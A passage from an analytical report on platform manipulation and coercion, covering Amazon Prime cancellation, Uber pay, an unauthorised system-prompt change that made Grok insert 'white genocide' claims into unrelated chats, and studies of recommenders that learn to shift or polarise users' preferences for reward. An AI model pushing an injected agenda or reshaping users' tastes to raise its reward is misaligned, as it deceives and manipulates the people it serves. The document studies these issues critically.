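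The reversals are still good evidence of manipulation because they help explain why the confusing wording survived. One internal memo described clarity projects as bringing membership down to "intentional and genuine members", so at least some staff understood that the projects were losing people who had not meant to join. The drop in subscriptions would not show this by itself, since the clearer pages could simply have been less persuasive.

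Amazon settled in September 2025, two days after opening arguments. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people, according to the FTC. It must also give customers a clear button for declining Prime and let them cancel easily by the same method they used to join. Ho's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* reports that Amazon says its current process already complied.

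The settlement doesn't prove that Amazon manipulated or coerced anyone. The company and its executives admitted no guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). The judge had already ruled that Amazon broke the law by showing Prime's terms only after collecting payment details, but whether cancelling was "simple" was still to be decided at trial.

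### Ride-hailing: pay that keeps changing

Ride-hailing apps can adjust both what they pay drivers and what they show them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers and trade union organisers to audit Uber in the UK. They analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, from before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Afterwards, pay was lower, Uber's share was higher, and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. Pay and work also became less predictable, and inequality between drivers grew.

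A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as more drivers competing for the same trips. Drivers who join an audit with a union may also differ from those who don't. Still, the 1.5 million trips provide a lot of evidence about what happened to these 258 drivers.

Lower pay isn't coercion by itself, any more than a merchant's higher prices are. But if a driver has a car loan and no other work, a platform that threatens to close his account unless he takes badly paid trips could well be coercing him.

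Unpredictable pay makes it harder to decide when to work, because a driver can't tell whether another hour will be worth it. That alone doesn't make the pay system manipulative, since weather also makes taxi work unpredictable. The notice telling an Uber driver that he is $10 short of $330 is more plausibly manipulative, at least if it keeps him driving against his own judgement, though another driver might be glad of the reminder.

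The test for modulation is whether a driver's own behaviour changes what the app offers him. The audit's findings on pay don't settle this, because growing inequality might come from offers tailored to individuals or just from some drivers working in better places and at better times.

An invented bonus scheme illustrates modulation. In the first week, an app offers two drivers £30 each for completing 20 trips. One reaches the target easily, so the next week the app raises his target to 24 trips. The other nearly stopped driving, so the app lowers his to 15. The bonus is now worth £1.25 a trip to the keen driver and £2 to the reluctant one. The app has used each driver's behaviour to work out how little it needs to pay him.

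So far this is an offer, because a driver who ignores the bonus loses nothing he had before. Now suppose the app also cuts ordinary fares a little each week and puts the money into bonuses. After a year, a driver who ignores the bonuses earns much less than he used to for the same work. He is still turning down an extra payment if the baseline is last week, but he is losing part of his normal pay if the baseline is the year before. An investigator who looks at only one week will miss the moral question of whether he is entitled to his old fares.

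### Grok: one instruction for everyone

On 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on X. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. Grok then began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about other subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments (Velez and colleagues). xAI told the press, including IT-Online, that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic".

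No user lost an option. Anyone could ignore the claims, ask again or use another chatbot, so Grok didn't coerce them.

It is harder to decide whether the new prompt manipulated users. They didn't know about the instruction, and someone who asks about their sinuses expects an answer about sinuses. But the interruptions were so strange that they revealed the influence. Unless an investigator finds people whose beliefs changed, it is safer to call the new prompt an attempt at manipulation.

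Even calling this an "attempt" requires some knowledge of what the person who changed the prompt wanted. The article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* notes that xAI did not reveal who the person was or how they did it. If the employee sincerely believed the claim, some trickery accounts would not count this as manipulation. Klenk's indifference view probably would, since telling a chatbot to bring up a topic regardless of the user's question is a poor way to show anybody reasons. Grok's output described an instruction to accept the claim as real and repeat it even in reply to unrelated questions. Such an instruction would be damning, but chatbots often invent such things, so an investigator needs the prompt itself.

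The episode was not modulation, because one instruction applied to everybody and the claims appeared regardless of what people were talking about. A modulated version would have waited for a suitable opening with each user and adapted its approach to her responses, which would have made it much harder for her to spot.

Afterwards xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Publishing them makes a crude instruction easier to catch, if the published prompt is the one in use, but it wouldn't reveal a bias introduced through training. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Two incidents in a few months suggest that xAI had weak control over who could edit the prompt, whatever the motives of the people who edited it.

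### A procedure for mixed cases

A wrong label often leads to a remedy that doesn't work. Explaining a threat more clearly won't help a courier who can't afford to refuse, and giving a misled customer more options won't help if she doesn't realise she needs them. The table lists the steps in order, with the evidence for each and a sign that the investigator has got that step wrong. Where evidence is missing, the right answer is "unknown" rather than "no".

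| Step | Evidence needed | Sign of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose one practice, the people it affects and a starting date | Dated versions of the design and the rules | The answer depends on which screen is examined, as with joining and leaving Prime |
| 2. Check the options | What the operator demanded, the penalty for refusing, and the person's income and alternatives | The investigator says "coercion", but the person can't name anything she was afraid would happen |
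| 3. Check the deliberation | What she believed and wanted before anyone explained the practice to her, and why the operator kept the design | The investigator says "manipulation", but users who understand the practice and have a working control choose the same thing and are content with it |
| 4. Check for feedback | Logs over time, and a comparison with users who behaved differently | The investigator says "modulation", but people who behave differently keep getting the same treatment |
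| 5. Add up the steps | The total change since the starting date, and whether the person can reverse it all at once | Every step looks harmless, but the person wants to go back when she sees the total, and can't |

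## Checking whether an engagement objective rewards changing users

The app's ranking system may have only followed the woman's growing interest in dieting, or it may have scored better because her interest grew. If a system scores better when users change in a certain way, it will tend to change other users too, and fixing her feed won't stop that. So an investigator needs to know what the system optimises and how far into the future it counts results.

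An engagement objective treats what people do as a record of what they want. Economists call the preferences they infer from choices "revealed preferences" and the ones people report when asked "stated preferences". The two often differ, which can make engagement a bad guide to what people want even when nobody's tastes have changed.

### The bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without thinking. The host concludes that she loves crisps and refills the bowl, but she is hoping he will move it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

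Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only what the reflective self gets out of the session. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive self and she moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. While she is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and after each one there is a probability q that she stays interested. Every item also costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average:

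- items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the time when she is still interested. The part with p covers the time afterwards, when she gets nothing from the items but keeps watching on impulse. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
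| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows have the same session length, but she is far better off in one than in the other. A company that sees only session length can't tell which change it has made. If it keeps increasing only moreishness, her sessions grow to 15 items, at which point she gets no net benefit. Beyond that she stops opening the app, which would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

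The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. Moreishness isn't always bad. If content becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, engagement and benefit can both rise, up to a point.

The model's least realistic assumption is that the reflective self can forecast, before she opens the app, how much she will watch on impulse. Someone who underestimates this could keep returning to an app that makes her worse off. The model explains how engagement can rise while users end up worse off, but because it holds their tastes fixed, it can't show whether a platform gains by changing what they like.

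### Asking Twitter users about their tweets

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap between revealed and stated preferences in February 2023. They recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and hid them until the survey. They also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

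Overall, they rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets that the ranking had picked 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, the ranking kept people on Twitter while showing them things they said they didn't want. For tweets in general, it gave them slightly more of what they wanted than a chronological feed did, so engagement ranking does reflect users' wishes to some extent.

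The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the person's political opponents and less hostility towards the person's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by people's stated preferences may therefore harm other people. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had picked, so a platform choosing from millions might do better. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

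### Feeds that ask

Several platforms now build survey answers into ranking. Facebook asks some viewers of Reels, its short videos, "How well does this video match your interests?" They choose one of five answers, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). A model trained on the answers helps rank videos for everyone. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that engagement, retention and satisfaction all rose. According to Meta's figures, relayed by Social Media Today, the match between recommendations and users' true interests went from 48.3% to more than 70%.

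*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar test on another short-video platform. For seven days, some users got a feed whose ranking took account of questionnaire answers. They watched for longer and reported more satisfaction than the comparison group.

These results suggest that a company can often please users without reducing the time they spend on its platform. The published tests probably overstate how often this happens, because a company has little reason to adopt or publicise a ranking that made people happier and got them to leave sooner. According to the Social Science Research Council, researchers from several universities have been working with Meta on a Facebook feed that responds to volunteers' feedback, which could give a more independent answer.

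The wording of the question also matters. The woman who can't look away from dieting videos might truthfully say they match her interests perfectly and still wish they didn't. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see more tweets like the one they were shown, which comes closer to asking what they endorse.

### Habit and self-control

People's behaviour can also show that they want to use an app less. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with 1,933 American adults. Participants installed an Android app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers looked for two components of addiction as economists define it. One is habit formation, in which using something now increases later use. The other is a self-control problem, in which people use something more than they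 planned to.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so about a fifth of the reduction lasted without payment.

To measure self-control, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. They probably wouldn't pay to limit their own use unless they expected to break their plans without the tool.

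Allcott and colleagues combine these results with an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The amount varied widely, with 22% of participants under 10 minutes a day and 13% over 100. People can also overuse something and still benefit a lot from it. Paying people to cut down raised their overall well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations.

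These participants had volunteered through Facebook advertisements during the pandemic, before short videos spread to most platforms. The researchers also guided them through setting their limits, so a tool that users had to find in a settings menu would probably have less effect. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), also reports that people seem to pay little attention to how habits form and to be only partly aware of their self-control problems. This is evidence against treating users as accurate forecasters, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model does.

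Habit formation means that what people do today affects what they do next month. The experiment didn't test whether this holds for increases in viewing as well as decreases, but if it does, a company that gets people to watch more now will also gain some of their time later. Its system is rewarded for that later gain only if the objective counts next month's viewing as well as today's.

### When a longer view favours changing the user

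Suppose a recommender can show a user either mixed or narrow content. Mixed content produces 0.5 units of engagement at every step. Narrow content produces only 0.3 at the first step because she finds it dull, but it narrows her taste, so it produces 0.8 at every later step.

| Steps counted | Total from mixed content | Total from narrow content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
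| 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

A system that looks one step ahead chooses mixed content, and one that looks three steps ahead chooses narrow content. If narrow content didn't change her taste, it would score 0.3 at each step, or 0.9 over three steps, which is far less than mixed content would score. So the whole advantage of narrow content comes from changing her taste.

Systems that look ahead often use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which series of actions brings the most reward. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor at each step. With a discount factor of 0.4, a unit of engagement counts for 0.4 at the second step and 0.16 at the third, and mixed content scores higher than narrow content over three steps. Narrow content scores higher once the factor rises above about 0.46. An engineer could therefore switch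 the system between these strategies by slightly changing the discount factor, without thinking about users' tastes.

The example doesn't show that the user is worse off. The numbers would be the same for someone who finds jazz dull at first and comes to love it.

### Drawing the incentive

Investigators can use causal influence diagrams to look for such rewards before a system has done anything. Squares represent decisions, circles represent things in the world, and diamonds represent rewards. Arrows show what affects what. If a circle lies on a path from a decision to a reward, the system's score can depend on how its decisions affect that thing. Tom Everitt and colleagues named this an instrumental control incentive. The term doesn't imply that the system wants or intends the effect.

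Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use these diagrams for news and social media feeds. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob's friends were in the photographs. The platform's records for them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. So the diagram needs a circle for interests that the platform never observes directly. Recommendations can affect those interests, which gives this path:

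recommendation now → later interests → later clicks → later reward

A system rewarded for a month of clicks can increase its reward by changing users' interests, because those interests affect what they click later, but a system rewarded only for the very next click can't gain this way.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if a system can affect users' interests and would get more reward by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. By this definition, the three-step recommender in the invented example exploits tampering, because it would have chosen mixed content if the user's taste had been fixed.

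The diagram alone doesn't show how much a system changes what its users like, or whether anyone would object to the change. Nearly any feed can affect what people like, so nearly every system rewarded for later engagement will have the path. For example, a language app that maximises lessons completed over a year has it, and its users may be very happy that they have come to enjoy Portuguese.

Removing the path doesn't prevent users from changing either. The dieting app's model predicts only whether the woman will finish and share the next video, yet her daily total rose from 10 to 40. Her taste may have changed even though the objective didn't reward the model for changing it.

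An incentive to change users may also come from the company's experiments, outside the model. Suppose a company tries fifty ranking formulas and keeps the ones that bring most people back a month later. Each formula might optimise only for the next video, but selecting formulas by their results after a month could favour those that change people's habits. An investigator who examines only the model would miss this incentive, so the diagram should include the company's experiments.

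### A recommender that polarised simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find such a strategy. A recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each for an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever a partisan user got an article from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on articles from her own side went up, to a maximum of 0.75. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan.

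They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. For left-wing users it settled on a strategy with three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly tried centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user this was.
2. For the next quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them.
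3. For the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often.

For right-wing users it did the reverse. It left the centrist alone because nothing it did would have changed that user's preferences. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not part of its training.

A rough calculation shows why the second phase increases total clicks. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, because a left-wing article would have got 0.4 instead of 0.1. Suppose seven such articles raise her left-wing click rate to the maximum of 0.75. They lose 2.1 clicks, but each of the 15 articles in the second half then gets an extra 0.35, which adds 5.25.

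A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm kept arriving at the polarising strategy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. But the similar rewards could also suggest that deliberate polarising added little. We can't tell from this comparison, because the crude recommender also showed users some opposing articles by chance and so polarised them a little.

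The simulated users became more partisan because of a rule the programmers wrote. The simulation shows that Q-learning can discover and use such a rule without anyone pointing it out. It doesn't show that real readers follow the rule, and Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that their simulation is far simpler than an industrial system.

One possible remedy is to reward the system according to a fixed model of what the user liked before the system influenced her, so that it gains nothing by changing her. But if she later becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, the system will keep treating her as uninterested. A better remedy has to separate the changes the feed causes from those that would have happened anyway.

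### Penalising preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to run this check before a company releases a new recommender. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model estimates each person's preferences at each step and how those preferences change in response to what the person sees. It can then simulate how the same people's preferences would change under the new recommender.

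The model's data includes users' choices but not their preferences. To infer the preferences, the researchers assume that a user is more likely to pick an item the better it suits her current preferences. If real users choose differently, for instance on impulse, the estimates could be wrong, although the method held up fairly well in a test where the assumed rule was slightly incorrect.

Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", preference changes that they trust not to be especially harmful, rather than trying to define bad ones. They treat large departures from these safe shifts as a warning. In one version, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. The other uses "natural preference shifts", the changes that would occur if she saw a random selection of items. A recommender does well if the items users choose would also have appealed to them under the safe preferences.

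The penalised system maximises the sum of ordinary engagement and both safety measures, with equal weight on each. The table gives results from simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
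| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning further ahead raised engagement but moved users towards the same narrow range of tastes. Judged by their initial preferences, the users' new choices had slightly negative value. The penalty largely corrected this. That isn't very surprising, since the researchers trained the system on the same measures they used to judge it, but it shows that the method can work when the estimates are good.

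Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss. Instagram's engineers thought a 0.118% loss of time in the feed was worth reporting, so a company would be unlikely to accept a 30% loss voluntarily. The loss of engagement on a real platform might be much smaller, because these simulated users were built to be easy to shift.

### Whose baseline?

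Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare how a user changes with how she would have changed if she could see everything available and had full control over her own development. Nobody can observe the second, so they use a random feed instead. But a random feed reflects whatever people upload. Suppose a third of the videos on the app were about dieting. A random feed would then show the woman more of them than her actual feed does in the sixth week, when they make up a fifth, and any effect they had on her would count as natural.

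Using her starting preferences avoids this problem but protects any taste that an earlier version of the feed created. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because people often follow accounts that the ranking first showed them, as Milli and colleagues note.

Data can show how far someone has moved from each of these baselines, but not which baseline to use. That choice depends on which influences on a person we regard as legitimate. Someone might choose the random feed because they think people should be exposed to the whole range of what others post, or the starting preferences because they think people should be left as they are. A company that reports a low "preference shift" should therefore say which baseline it used and why, and an investigator should check whether the shift is still low against a different one.

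### Changes that people want

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that no baseline of this sort is enough. Some people welcome the change a recommender causes, and a penalty on change would deny it to them. To tell wanted changes from unwanted ones, a designer has to know people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, much like second-order desires.

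Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. If a cookery feed gradually changed his taste, he would benefit, even though the feed would score badly against his original preferences.

People also care how they change. The author might be happy to acquire a taste for mushrooms by trying good recipes, but not because an app had secretly hidden every dish without them. Ashton and Franklin call this a preference-change preference. It means people can object to how they acquired a taste even if they wanted to have it.

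This seems right for the dieting feed. The woman trying to lose weight may want to become keener on diet advice, while the woman in recovery wants to become less keen, and both could have moved equally far from any baseline.

It is much harder to say how an app should find these out. Ashton and Franklin suggest that it could warn people about the likely effect of a recommendation and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn about violence. But the app would have to predict how a video will affect a particular viewer, which film ratings don't do, and few people would put up with 200 warnings a day. More practically, they also suggest that the app could tell a user what it has inferred about her, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her correct it. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment are another source of evidence, because someone who sets a limit on an app is acting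 on a wish about her own behaviour.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy the new ones. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how easily a feed could shift them. It would therefore help to ask people about their meta-preferences before they have used a feed for long, and to record the answers.

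### Making people easier to predict

Engineers usually try to make predictions more accurate with better models or more data, and treat people's behaviour as fixed. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, point out that a platform could also make its predictions more accurate by pushing people's behaviour towards them.

In the main example, which is fictitious, a platform wants to sell an insurer predictions of how risky each driver is. It measures risk by how much people use its app while driving. To show its accuracy, the platform makes predictions for a sample of drivers, which the insurer can check a week later. Suppose it predicts 30 minutes a day for a driver who would otherwise have used the app for 20. During the week, it sends him extra notifications until he reaches 28. This reduces the error from 10 minutes to 2, but it also makes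 him a more dangerous driver.

The insurer loses as well. It bought the predictions because they looked accurate, but they may be much less accurate for drivers the platform hasn't pushed. It also wanted safe drivers, but the platform has made the risky ones worse.

Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that any platform does this. Their argument applies most directly to a system rewarded for accurate predictions. An engagement objective rewards predictability only when it helps the system choose items that people will engage with. A user who skips every video, for example, is perfectly predictable but earns the company nothing. Carroll and colleagues built a benefit from predictability into their simulation by making users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more reward from them.

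### What is known about systems in use

None of these simulations shows that a deployed platform changes its users because its objective rewards doing so. In each one, the researchers set how easily users would change and made sure that some changes would be rewarded. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that. Real tastes may shift too slowly, or for too many other reasons, for a system to learn how to shift them.

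Recent reports from companies show that their objectives extend beyond the next click. *SWIM* (2026) describes a seven-day test of a new way to choose between candidate lists on the main feed of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users. The engineers judged it by time spent in the app, which rose by 0.351%, and by a measure of whether people kept coming back over the following week, which rose by 0.048%. Kuaishou's users average over two hours a day, so the extra time comes to about 25 seconds a day for each user.

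Pinterest goes further and trains its ranking on later behaviour. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) explains that the model learns from whether people return to items they saved, over periods of up to seven days. In a two-month test with around 12 million users in each group, clicks on items that people had come back to rose by roughly 1%. A causal influence diagram of this system would contain the path through later interests. But the test doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed. People may return to a saved recipe because they want to cook it.

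There is also evidence that a feed in use can change people. In an experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). A control incentive would require the shift in opinion to have caused some of the extra engagement, and these results don't show whether it did.

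A company could test this by giving two random groups different rankings for six weeks, then switching both to an identical feed that ignores their earlier clicks. If the groups still behave differently, the rankings have changed the users and not just what they saw. In the invented example, users who had spent the six weeks on narrow content would engage with it at a rate of 0.8, while users who had seen mixed content would start at 0.3. That difference would show that the ranking had changed its users in a way that was worth something to the company. Allcott and colleagues used payments in a similar test, which didn't need the platforms' permission, and kept measuring after the payments had stopped.

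## Measuring gradual influence in feeds

To show that a feed changed its users, an investigator has to estimate what they would have been like without it, which nobody can observe directly. Investigators usually assign many people at random to one of two feeds and compare the groups. Random assignment spreads everything else that might change people roughly evenly between the groups.

The choice of comparison feed determines what the experiment measures. Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one measures the overall effect of the ranking, while comparing it with the same feed minus dieting videos measures only the effect of those videos. The experiment also has to last long enough for a gradual change to happen.

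Clicks are a poor outcome to measure because they can rise just because the feed offers more of something, as in the dieting example. Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on self-reports, and their timing matters. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents just after reading tweets picked by the engagement ranking. This was a reaction to particular tweets, and it might have faded by the evening.

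### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier and colleagues ran the most informative test so far. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help by paying people to stay on one or the other. Their main sample was 4,965 active American users, who answered one survey at the start and another about seven weeks later.

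Before the experiment, 76% of these people used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one measuring the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who started on the chronological feed, and the other measuring the effect of turning it off for the rest. In both, the comparison group kept its original feed.

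| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points* |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points* |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points* |
| Index of all the questions on policy and current news (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations* |
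| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 standard deviations* | 0.00 standard deviations* |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 standard deviations* |

\* Not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. The index in the fourth row is the safest result to rely on because it combines many questions into one test. A researcher who tests many questions separately will find some differences by chance.

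Seven weeks of X's algorithm had no detectable effect on whether people identified as Republicans or how much they disliked the other party. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change. The changes in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to be sure.

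The researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also contained about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal posts.

### How far to trust the result

Some participants didn't stick to their assigned feed. In the final survey, 85% said they had complied always or most of the time. The figure was 89% among people with the browser extension, which recorded the setting directly. Gauthier and colleagues compared people by their assigned feed, whether or not they used it. This keeps the groups comparable but usually makes effects look smaller than they are. The results were similar when they looked only at people whose compliance the extension had confirmed.

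About 21.8% of participants dropped out before the final survey. This could bias the results if, for example, liberals who hated the algorithmic feed dropped out while liberals on the chronological feed stayed. The drop-out rates for the two assigned feeds were almost identical, at 21.7% and 21.9%, although people who had to switch feeds left slightly more often than people who didn't. The researchers also used a method called Lee bounds to recalculate the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left, and concluded that drop-outs did not explain the findings.

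The small sample behind the main result is a bigger limitation. Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, of whom 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed. The estimated effect on views of the Trump investigations was 5.5 points, which is about 32 of the 580 people who switched. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

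The group that switched the algorithm off was much larger, with 3,759 people including its comparison group. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 standard deviations for the overall index. If switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on, the result should have been around −0.12, well outside that range. So a small sample alone doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

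It could still reflect differences between the people in each group. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but no survey question measured how much people like to control what they read, which might affect both their choice of feed and their reaction to losing it. Many of those who chose the chronological feed had also presumably seen the algorithmic feed before opting out of it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who had turned it off, and new users might react differently.

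### The accounts that people went on following

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry is partly explained by whom people follow. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts people followed, and they had little reason to go back and unfollow anyone.

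This changes what a chronological feed contains. The researchers looked at the chronological feed each person would have seen at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they were assigned to. The feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't. There was no such difference at the start.

A test that switches the algorithm off can miss gradual influence. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, 10 of them run by activists, and all accounts post equally often. Her chronological feed is 10% activist posts. She switches to an algorithmic feed, which is 20% activist posts, and over the next few months she follows 20 more accounts that it shows her, 10 of them run by activists. If she then switches back, 20 of her 120 accounts belong to activists, so her chronological feed is now 17% activist posts.

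Switching the algorithm on raised the share of activist posts from 10% to 20%, but switching it off reduced the share only from 20% to 17%. A researcher who ran only the second test would be looking for the effects of a 3-point change and might conclude that the algorithm hardly mattered.

Lasting influence doesn't even require new accounts. Someone who gives up French lessons will still know French seven weeks later, which doesn't show that the lessons taught her nothing. Likewise, someone persuaded by posts that crime is the most important issue may go on thinking so after the posts have gone.

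The explanation is plausible but incomplete. People may have followed more conservative accounts because their opinions had already shifted. The researchers also never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, which would be the most direct way to see whether an effect lasts.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no political effect. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics and Meta ran together around the 2020 American election. It had around 40,000 volunteers, according to the Inquirer's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*. From late September to late December, some of them got a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram, while the rest kept the algorithmic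 one.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and spent some of the time saved on TikTok and YouTube. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. But the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes their conclusion that "our findings rule out even modest effects".

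*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude. Princeton University's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports on a related experiment in which about 23,000 users got a feed without any reshared posts. Their opinions didn't measurably change either, although they may have learned less about the news.

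These large, careful studies are good evidence that a few months of a different Facebook feed don't make Americans noticeably less polarised. The X experiment also found no effect on polarisation in either direction. However, the main Facebook experiment only switched the algorithm off. Its participants had already used algorithmic feeds, and they kept the friends, pages and groups they had collected, so the experiment provides little evidence about what years of the algorithm had already done to them.

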